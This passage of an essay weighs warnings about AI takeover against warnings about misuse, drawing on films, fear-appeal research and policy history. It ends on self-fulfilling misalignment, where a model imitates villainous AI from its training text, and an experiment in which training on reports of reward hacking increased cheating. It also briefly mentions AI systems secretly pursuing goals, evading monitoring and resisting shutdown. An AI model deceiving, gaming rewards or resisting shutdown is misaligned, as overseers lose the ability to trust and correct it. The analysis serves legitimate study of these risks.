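| Takeover | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 5 |
| Catastrophic misuse | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 5 |

In this example, both warnings are worth giving. Misuse is more likely than takeover, but takeover has the larger expected loss. The misuse warning is still the better choice because it removes a much larger share of the risk it addresses. If the takeover warning removed 1% of its risk instead of 0.1%, its benefit would rise to 100 and it would be the better choice. So two people could agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about which story to tell, because they disagree about how much each warning would reduce the risk.

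The share can also be negative. Suppose the takeover warning persuades a government to build powerful AI faster, before a rival does, and this raises the risk by 0.1%. The warning then does 10 units of harm on top of its cost of 5. High stakes increase the harm from a counterproductive warning as well as the value of a helpful one. Anyone who uses Price's principle to justify publicity has to consider both possibilities.

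Nobody has measured how much any story about AI reduces the risk, but the effect would depend on who must be persuaded and whether effective measures exist. Only a few companies build the most powerful systems, so a takeover story might do a great deal of good by persuading a small number of executives or officials. But no one has a proven method of controlling machines much cleverer than people, and a frightened official might fund work that fails. Practical measures against misuse already exist, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA before dispatching them, and so do police forces and courts. But potential criminals far outnumber AI companies, and many will ignore any story.

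A story's value also depends on what its audience already knows. People who have seen a dozen films about killer robots probably gain little from another, but they might learn something new from a realistic account of how AI agents evade monitoring. Some precautions also reduce both dangers. If companies protect their models against theft and monitor their agents closely, they hinder both criminals and AI systems acting on their own. A story that leads to such measures should get credit for both effects, whether its villain is a human or a machine.

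### *The Day After* and Ronald Reagan

On 10 October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. ABC broadcast it on 20 November to about 100 million Americans. According to Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast*, its director, Nicholas Meyer, meant it as a warning to the world and hoped it would prevent Reagan's re-election. But an ABC executive insisted that the film took no political position and that its only message was that nuclear war is horrible, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*.

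Reagan won the election easily, but many people believe the film changed his mind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the film a turning point for foreign policy. Shortly after seeing it, Reagan said in a speech that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. A few years later, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a category of nuclear weapons.

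The documents support a weaker claim. Reagan (1983) wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October that the film was "very effective & left me greatly depressed", which is first-hand evidence of a strong emotional effect. But he concluded that America must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. On 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" and present it as proof that the administration should carry on as before. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was to appear on ABC straight after the broadcast.

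Reagan had other reasons to worry about nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes briefings in 1982, more than a year before the film, in which officials took him through the American nuclear war plan and what a Soviet attack could do to the United States. He received another briefing on the day of that November diary entry and called it "a most sobering experience". In the same entry he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them. Intelligence reports later strengthened his belief that they were afraid. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2013) show that he responded to the reports by saying he would like to meet the Soviets "face to face" and explore whether they saw America as a threat. His dream of a world without nuclear weapons also predated the film. In March 1983 he had called for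 defences that would make them "impotent and obsolete".

The film may have contributed, but nobody can say how much. An interviewee in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* notes a tendency to think that it especially influenced Reagan because he had been a Hollywood actor. His acting career makes the story more appealing but doesn't make it better supported.

The film had mixed effects on the public. Survey evidence cited in Powell's master's thesis at the University of Chicago shows that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared. The film did little to change opinion about a freeze on nuclear weapons. However, researchers who questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards found substantial effects on how much they thought about nuclear war, how likely they considered it and whether they intended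 to do something about it. Many of these effects also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film, so the publicity and arguments around it probably mattered as much as the scenes of destruction.

### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

The case for *WarGames* is stronger. In this 1983 thriller, a teenager breaks into a military computer while looking for games to play and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it in early June, and on 8 June he described the plot to a White House meeting of cabinet members and congressmen and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, promised to find out. A week later he told Reagan that the problem was much worse than the president thought. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* draws on the journalist Fred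 Kaplan's account of this story in his book *Dark Territory*.

Fifteen months after the meeting, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed a classified directive on the security of government computers and communications. Modern War Institute's *Video Fred Kaplan discusses cyber warfare secrecy* gives the directive's number, NSDD-145, and its title, the National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security. The directive is well documented, but its link with the film depends mainly on Kaplan's account. Most retellings repeat that account, so they don't independently confirm it. Still, the account gives a date, names the people involved and describes a plausible chain of events, from the president's question to Vessey's inquiry, working groups and a directive. The evidence for *The Day After* includes nothing comparable.

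Computer scientists had been warning about intruders since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*. The film seems to have brought an existing problem to the attention of someone with the power to order an investigation. Officials could then check the story against the facts, and they found that the problem was real. Four decades later, an aide to Joe Biden told a similar story about a *Mission: Impossible* film. The oral history's claim that we can thank *WarGames* for the absence of accidental nuclear wars is greatly overstated, because the directive concerned computer security, not the command of nuclear weapons.

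*WarGames* also contains both stories people now tell about AI. A human intruder starts the crisis, and then a military computer that cannot tell a game from a war continues it by itself. The government acted on the danger of intruders, for which it had experts, agencies and practical measures. This fits the calculation above, in which a warning is worth more when its audience can do something about the danger. But this is only one film and one government, and no military computer in 1984 could have behaved like the one in *WarGames*.

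### *Slaughterbots*

*Slaughterbots* is a warning about misuse. The Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell released this short film in November 2017, when diplomats were meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention. An executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that can recognise a face and fire an explosive charge into the victim's head. Swarms of these drones then murder politicians and students. The drones kill whoever their unknown owners choose and never rebel. At the end, Russell appears as himself and calls for a ban.

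Millions of people watched the film online, and campaigners showed it to diplomats at the Geneva meeting. So we know it reached its intended audience, which is rare for a warning of this kind. There is much less evidence that it changed any government's position. States had been discussing such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and they had arranged the 2017 meeting before the film came out. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, but by the end of 2025 states had not agreed on a binding ban. Many other people had campaigned for a ban during those years, and the drones used in wars had also worried diplomats.

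The defence analyst Paul Scharre criticised the film soon after its release, arguing that armies could defend themselves against small drones and that governments had no plans to mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction. Russell and his colleagues defended the scenario. The exchange shows that specific warnings have the advantage of letting experts check their assumptions. It also shows that a misuse story can be as open to a charge of exaggeration as a story about rogue machines.

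The film called for a treaty, which needs the consent of the states that most want the weapon. *WarGames* made no demands, yet Reagan could order an investigation the same week. A warning's value depends partly on how many people must agree before anything happens, even when its demand is clear.

### *AI 2027* and who read it

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues in April 2025. In it, an American company uses AI to speed up its research and produces systems that secretly pursue goals of their own. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company races a Chinese rival and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its systems, but this leaves a small group of people with enormous power that they could misuse.

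In May 2025 the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. His statement is good evidence that he read it, but not that it changed his mind about policy. When Douthat asked whether the government might pause AI development if it got out of hand, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Two months later the White House published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. The administration was committed to competing with China before *AI 2027* appeared, so it would be unfair to blame the scenario for the strategy. But Vance could evidently read a story about a disastrous race and still believe that his country had to stay in it.

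Of the four warnings, *WarGames* has the strongest evidence of having changed a policy. We know who saw or read the other three, and in Reagan's case how he felt, but no documented decision clearly depended on them. People also remember these four because they were famous. There must be dozens of frightening films and scenarios for each of them that no official acted on, so even a success rate of one in four would greatly overstate how often an ordinary warning changes policy.

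### Successful warnings look like false alarms

If people heed a warning and the disaster does not happen, they may conclude that there was never any danger. Dupuy observes that nobody thanks a prophet of doom if the disaster comes, and everyone laughs at him if it doesn't. Dupuy quotes Jonas's defence of alarmists, that "to have been wrong may have been their merit".

A warning may have prevented the disaster it predicted, but anyone whose prediction failed can claim this, so the claim needs evidence. One approach is to compare places that took precautions with places that did not. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that could not handle the new date, and little went wrong. Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* notes that the preparation may have averted a disaster in the countries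 that invested seriously in it, and then considers those that did not. If places that had done little also avoided serious trouble, some of the money was probably wasted. The comparison is imperfect, because the less prepared countries may have had fewer computers or used software that others had already repaired.

Nobody can make this comparison for a takeover, because it would affect everyone. Those who warn about one could still predict earlier signs, for example that systems will resist shutdown more often as they become more capable unless engineers intervene. Others can then check whether this happens and whether a particular precaution makes a difference.

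### Failed prophecies cost credibility

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists the disasters that were supposed to end industrial civilisation, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and says that the demand for technological apocalypses seems much greater than the supply. Someone who has heard a dozen such predictions might reasonably discount the next one.

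Failed predictions of human extinction are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. The same isn't true of lesser disasters. If overpopulation had caused mass starvation and the collapse of society, many people would have survived to record it, so those who confidently predicted it deserve to lose some credibility.

Some of the fears also led to action. After the First World War, many people expected more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. According to Palladium, statesmen as well as the public shared this fear, and it contributed to the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships. Neither prevented the Second World War. A warning can therefore be sensible, produce the institutions its supporters asked for, and still not prevent the disaster. Palladium accepts that we should judge each prediction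 by its own reasoning, and the failures of other predictions are not evidence of whether a particular AI system will resist its operators.

People who give warnings can limit the damage to their credibility by stating their uncertainty and avoiding unnecessary dates. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, although Kokotajlo's central estimate for its main events at the time was 2028. A specific date helps a story spread, but if the predicted events don't happen by then, critics will remember the date even if the argument was sound.

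### Any imagined catastrophe can claim attention

If a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves attention however unlikely it is, anyone can demand attention by imagining something terrible. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and threatens unimaginably large harm if you refuse. You are almost certain he is lying, but if he makes the threat large enough, multiplying probability by loss seems to favour handing over the wallet.

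Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and gives two answers. The first is that we should rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and the second is that the probabilities they claim for AI are "very far from tiny". The second answer is sound but limited. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is far higher than the probability of the mugger's threat, but it comes from one side of a dispute among experts, and somebody who thinks the true probability is one in a billion will not accept it. A further safeguard is that the calculation also includes the share of the risk that a warning would remove. Giving the mugger your wallet would almost certainly prevent nothing, and neither would a horror story that leaves its audience with nothing useful to do.

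A harder problem arises when imagined catastrophes support opposite policies. Vance worried that an American pause would leave his country at the mercy of Chinese AI, which is also a prophecy of doom. Others fear that strict control of AI will require a surveillance state, or that a long delay will lead to deaths that new medicines could have prevented. Jonas's rule gives prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss, but it doesn't help us choose between two dooms, such as an AI takeover and an AI-powered tyranny. Choosing between them requires some idea of how likely each one is and how the proposed remedy for one would affect the risk of the other. For example, a government that centralises control of AI to prevent a takeover may make that control easier for a future tyrant to seize.

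## When warnings produce fear without useful action

A warning can frighten millions of people and still achieve nothing if they see no way to reduce the danger. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. Frightened people may also do harm by attacking those they blame or by accepting laws that give a government too much power.

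### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to alarming messages. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, people may stop paying attention, turn on the person who warned them, or forget and play down what they heard. Each reaction relieves their anxiety without reducing the danger.

The communication researcher Kim Witte later proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when this happens. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, calls it one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. In Witte's model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems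 minor, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could manage it. Those who answer yes to both take the action, which Witte called danger control. Those who feel helpless turn to what Witte called fear control, dealing with their own distress by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or dismissing the warning as manipulation.

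A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung on a leaflet may quit if she thinks she can, but may throw the leaflet away if she has already failed five times. A film in which a superintelligence kills everyone leaves its audience in much the same position as a smoker who doubts she can quit. Most people in the *Scary Robots* survey did not think they could influence how AI develops.

Americans' inaction seems to fit the model, but their poll answers do not. SmarterArticles asks why so many people tell pollsters that they fear extinction and so few do anything about it. About 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026 that the campaign group PauseAI called the largest ever organised specifically around AI safety. People in denial would tell pollsters that the risk was small, but a majority of Americans say the opposite. Many of them may have more pressing worries, or know of nothing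 useful to do.

### What fear appeals achieve

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combines the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The paper reports the difference as *d*, the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation.

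| Messages compared | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a single action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
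| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
| Very frightening instead of moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would be more persuaded than one from the comparison group about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

These results support only part of Witte's theory. Messages worked about twice as well when they included a remedy, but on average they also worked without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired. They also found that making a moderately frightening message more frightening added nothing, so a campaigner who has already alarmed people should probably use the remaining time to explain what they can do.

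An average can still hide people who react badly, and the results varied much more between experiments than chance would explain. In Smalec and Klingle's study of bulimia, the effect was −0.60 without a statement about efficacy and 1.40 with one. Witte would predict this reversal, but each sample had only 22 people. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* warns that defensive reactions may be most common among the people who most need to change. Specialists have continued to argue about fear appeals since 2015. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues maintain that these appeals work only in very rare cases, and several other researchers have published objections.

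Behaviour is harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

### Fear about the climate

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether messages of doom make people give up. In their 2009 paper "Fear Won't Do It", Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole concluded that frightening images attract attention to climate change but rarely lead to real personal engagement. The title is too sweeping if it means that fear has no effect. The 13 samples on the environment and society in Tannenbaum's analysis show a positive average effect, although the true effect could be close to zero.

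In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger experiment, which tested 11 ways of engaging people with climate change on more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. Gloomy information increased people's willingness to share a post about climate change more than any other approach. However, none of the approaches increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it.

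Stronger feelings did not lead to action in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) either. American parents who read letters describing life after climate change felt more empathy with people living in 2050, but they did not become detectably more willing to support climate policies or give to charity. The letters may have seemed artificial, since an AI model wrote them, but the result is still a reason not to judge a film by how much it moves its audience.

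### From personal health to public danger

Someone who fears lung cancer can stop smoking, but people can't protect themselves from an AI takeover by changing their own habits. Only governments and companies can do much to prevent one, so to act on a warning, an ordinary person must believe that public pressure would help to bring about a law, that officials would enforce it and that it would work. Psychologists call confidence in what a group can do together "collective efficacy". It depends on trust as well as on knowing the remedy. In a survey of Americans, *Public opinion and the rise of digital minds* found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning advanced systems.

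People also don't need to understand a technology to trust its regulators. *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk*, a forum post that compares past systems of regulation, argues that legislators have often regulated technology they barely understood, and that this did not undermine public confidence when the harms were visible and the oversight tools were credible. If that is right, it is more useful to end a story about an AI takeover by telling readers that independent inspectors can halt an unsafe training run, provided this is true, than by explaining the mathematics of alignment.

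Health messages also usually describe a danger to the reader personally, whereas people tend to worry more about what AI will do to society. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, only 2.4% of respondents were more concerned about themselves than about society. Little of the older research tested threats to a whole society, but a 1965 study by F. A. Powell found an effect of 0.84 when a message described a threat to the listener's family and 0.01 when it described a threat to the nation. His groups had fewer than 30 people, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it might help explain why parents respond strongly to stories about chatbots and children.

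Fear appeals work better for single actions than for habits. This favours AI campaigners, because signing a petition or writing to a legislator is more like getting a vaccination than like giving up alcohol. The health research can't show whether enough people will do these things to change a policy.

Witte's model may apply more directly to the few people who have power over AI. J.D. Vance, for example, has doubts about a pause that China might not join. Frightening him more would not remove those doubts, but a credible way to check that China was keeping an agreement might.

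### Messages about AI, with and without a remedy

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether a remedy helps. For her master's degree at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles said that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The frightening one covered only the risks, while the hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce them.

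The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences among the three could be due to chance. Johanna thinks the hopeful article succeeded at least partly because its readers believed more strongly that regulation would work. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most.

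As in the health research, fear helped even without a remedy, and belief in a remedy helped too. The findings also suggest that the best message depends on the policy. Johanna urges caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone may have made the difference.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than catastrophe, a frequent focus of public discussion of AI. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children.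 Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This is some evidence that a misuse story motivates people more than an extinction story. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade. It also recorded what people said would move them, not what they did. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which had already studied how to mobilise the public on AI.

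Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for existential risk partly by people's reluctance to think about their own death. Findings by Tannenbaum and colleagues give this explanation little support, because messages that mentioned death had positive average effects, both on the same day and more than two weeks later. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that a takeover is unlike anything people have experienced. This explanation seems more plausible, and events have since partly tested it.

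In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who continuously recorded their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second version instead described the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering began to seem plausible. Participants also started mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001*, perhaps because the new script acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction.

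In the first round, people supported six specific policies, including emergency off switches and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked the individual measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" So naming a remedy may not be enough to make people believe that action will work. The groups were small, and there was no control group. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not explain all of the improvement.

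Stories about real victims could also help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories about individual victims raised concern about AI more than statistics did. Writers can find real victims of fraud or harmful chatbots, but they have to invent victims of an AI takeover.

Describing AI as if it were human matters less than critics of the Terminator might expect. Participants in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) answered questions before and after reading passages that varied in how human they made AI sound. The immediate effects on their views were modest, including on their views about whether people might lose control of AI. But films are much more vivid than passages of text, and years of such language could have a larger effect.

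None of these experiments separates the effect of the danger described from the effect of including a remedy. To do that, researchers would need four versions of one article, describing either AI takeover or human misuse, with or without a remedy. They could then count how many readers of each version wrote to a legislator.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had earlier told podcast reporters that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams also reports that Moreno-Gama had a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill.

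Abrams argues that a person who expects the apocalypse will accept greater risks and may think ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She points out that the Islamic State used visions of the end of the world to justify its brutality. Her other example from the AI world is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to believe that AI threatened humanity and that violence against it was justified. Abrams does not say that any of the six died because of AI, which makes the group weaker evidence than the attack on Altman's home.

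The suspect held his belief before the attack, and it could well have been a motive. That does not show that he got it from apocalyptic rhetoric, or that calmer warnings would have stopped him. Abrams herself cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, around 100 million adults, believed they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anyone. The Islamic State also told its followers to kill, while AI campaigners such as PauseAI organise marches. Before the attack, New Humanist described AI safety activism as small and quiet.

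A warning heard by hundreds of millions of people could still do terrible harm if it led even a handful of them to violence. That risk is real, but it is not a sufficient reason to suppress a true warning. If engineers have good grounds to think that a product could kill many people, the public has a right to know, and silence would also prevent peaceful remedies. Abrams agrees that AI leaders must be open about risks, but she objects to "doomerism" and wants a narrative based on facts, not fear. That distinction is hard to apply when the facts are frightening. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, for example, would alarm people however calmly he stated it.

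Speakers still have some control over how dangerous their warnings are. In Witte's terms, an attacker has found an action that he thinks will reduce the danger, so he is not helpless. Someone who says that doom is certain and that governments will never act makes legal remedies look useless, and an unstable listener may conclude that only violence is left. A speaker who admits uncertainty, explains what laws could achieve and condemns violence gives that listener less reason to think so. No experiment has tested this, but the precautions are easy to take and should make the warning more useful to everyone else.

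Misuse stories might increase the risk of violence at least as much, because their villains are people. A story about executives who plan to use AI to rule the world offers obvious targets. Takeover stories can offer the same targets if they blame the people who build the machines. Such violence can also happen without a story about superintelligence. Ted Kaczynski, the American who spent nearly 20 years sending bombs to people he associated with technology, was angry at industrial society as a whole.

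### Emergency powers and rules made in panic

Governments can also overreact. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms, then regret it when the fear fades. It argues laws on AI should follow public debate and be limited, open to challenge and reversible. The European Union's AI Act does well on most of these points, but has no expiry dates that would force legislators to reconsider it. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes without an act of parliament or Congress. New Humanist considers this a weakness, though the institutes could only make recommendations.

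Fear seems to make people more willing to accept restrictions. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes research in which people with more fearful personalities were more accepting of pandemic rules. This is only a correlation, and accepting those rules was often sensible. A measure is an overreaction if it imposes a greater burden than the danger justifies or lasts longer than necessary, not merely because frightened people supported it.

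There is little sign so far that fear of an AI takeover has led legislators to pass laws in a panic. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators spent three years on it. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a hoax, according to SmarterArticles. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence that month, but they announced their bill five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation set off the public alarm.

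Emergency powers over AI could be unusually hard to give up, though. A pandemic ends, but if a dangerous AI system can be built, it will remain possible to build and probably become cheaper. A government could therefore always claim that the emergency continued. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that the world may not have decades to respond to AI, as it had with climate change. If he is right, slow deliberation also has risks, and governments would do better to prepare limited powers in advance than to improvise them after a disaster.

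Governments have overreacted to human enemies more often than to machines. Less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States enacted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance. Congress gave many of the new powers expiry dates, then made most of them permanent in 2006. The government secretly used one provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Expiry dates are a useful safeguard, but legislators who are still afraid can remove them.

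Fear of AI misuse could justify something similar. If anyone with a laptop might design a deadly virus, the police have a reason to watch everyone with a laptop. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning to its extreme and imagined a world in which everyone wears cameras and microphones so that nobody can secretly build a devastating weapon. He suggested that such a system might prove necessary, though he did not recommend introducing it straight away.

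Preventing a takeover might require less surveillance of ordinary people, as long as only a few companies with huge data centres can build the most dangerous systems. Inspectors could watch those companies and leave everyone else alone. If such systems ever ran on home computers, the takeover story would justify the same intrusion as the story about the virus. A story about a government that uses AI to control its citizens, by contrast, gives its audience good reason to oppose expanding that government's surveillance powers.

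## How stories influence the people who build AI and the models themselves

Many of the people who build AI grew up with stories about it, and their models learn from text that contains those stories. A story meant as a warning could therefore help cause the danger it describes, either by inspiring someone to build the dangerous machine or by giving a model an example to imitate. Sarah Dillon told the University of Cambridge that more varied fiction could influence both AI research and the data that AI systems use.

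### The Torment Nexus

In November 2021, the comedy writer Alex Blechman posted a joke on Twitter. A science-fiction author says he invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company announces that it has at last created the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. Facebook had recently renamed itself Meta, after the metaverse, a virtual world in Neal Stephenson's dystopian novel *Snow Crash*.

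The joke caught on because many people believe that technologists admire the machines in a story and miss its point. The novelist Charles Stross argued in Scientific American in 2023 that billionaires had mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. Another novelist, Vajra Chandrasekera, partly blames writers, who say they were only warning people but also meant to make the technology sound cool.

Borrowed names are weak evidence for the complaint, though. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, takes its name from the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, so its founders knew the book. But governments would have wanted such software anyway, and the founders might have built the same thing without reading Tolkien.

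### What researchers and founders read

For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They identified six areas in which literature plays a role: career choice, research focus, community formation, public communication, ethical thinking and ideas about how technology and society might develop. The first two matter most here because they affect who builds AI and what they build. A pilot study with twenty interviews can show that books have such effects, but not how common the effects are or whether frightening books influence researchers more than hopeful ones.

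The influence goes back to the early years of AI and isn't confined to robot stories. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, to describe how literature influenced his life and work.

Evidence of influence is more direct for non-fiction warnings. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman praised the book in a blog post, where he described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men helped found OpenAI in December 2015, and the email became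 public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

Altman's reasoning depends on a frightening story and on two assumptions, that somebody will build the machine whatever happens and that he and his colleagues would do it more safely than their rivals. A reader who accepted the danger but thought governments could stop the technology would campaign for a ban instead. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, defends its work with much the same argument as Altman's.

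In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of Altman's fiercest critics, wants AGI development to stop. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Part of his account is easy to corroborate, since DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

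It is much harder to say how much the warnings sped up AI. Google bought DeepMind before *Superintelligence* appeared, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Powerful AI would probably have arrived without the warnings, though perhaps later and from different companies. The warnings also brought people into safety research. Some of these researchers, at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed a way of training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, which later helped turn language models into a popular product.

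Cheerful fiction might draw people into building AI just as effectively. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent machines look after a society where nobody needs to work. Musk named his rockets' floating landing platforms after spaceships in the series. Replacing every story about a treacherous computer with one about a kind computer might therefore make people keener to build AI.

### How a model could learn to play the villain

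Language models might be open to influence from stories in a more literal way. The hypothesis runs as follows:

1. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining.
2. To predict well, the model has to pick up how different kinds of character usually behave. Detectives look for clues, and computers in thrillers lock the doors.
3. A good deal of the text about AI describes machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Some of it is fiction, and some is research on how to prevent this.
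4. In later stages, known as post-training, developers teach the model to act as a helpful AI assistant.
5. When the assistant meets a situation that post-training did not cover, it may do what an AI in its pretraining text would probably have done.

Researchers call the result "self-fulfilling misalignment". A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people who develop or use it. The hypothesis requires only that the model continues a familiar story, not that it secretly wants to be evil.

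A 2025 Anthropic experiment showed that what a model reads about itself in training can change its behaviour. As AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes it, researchers trained Claude on one of two sets of invented documents. One set said that Claude constantly engaged in reward hacking (finding a way to score well on a task without doing it properly), and the other said that it never did. The version trained on reports of cheating cheated more. But the documents referred to Claude by name, which few novels do, and even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

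### The first controlled test

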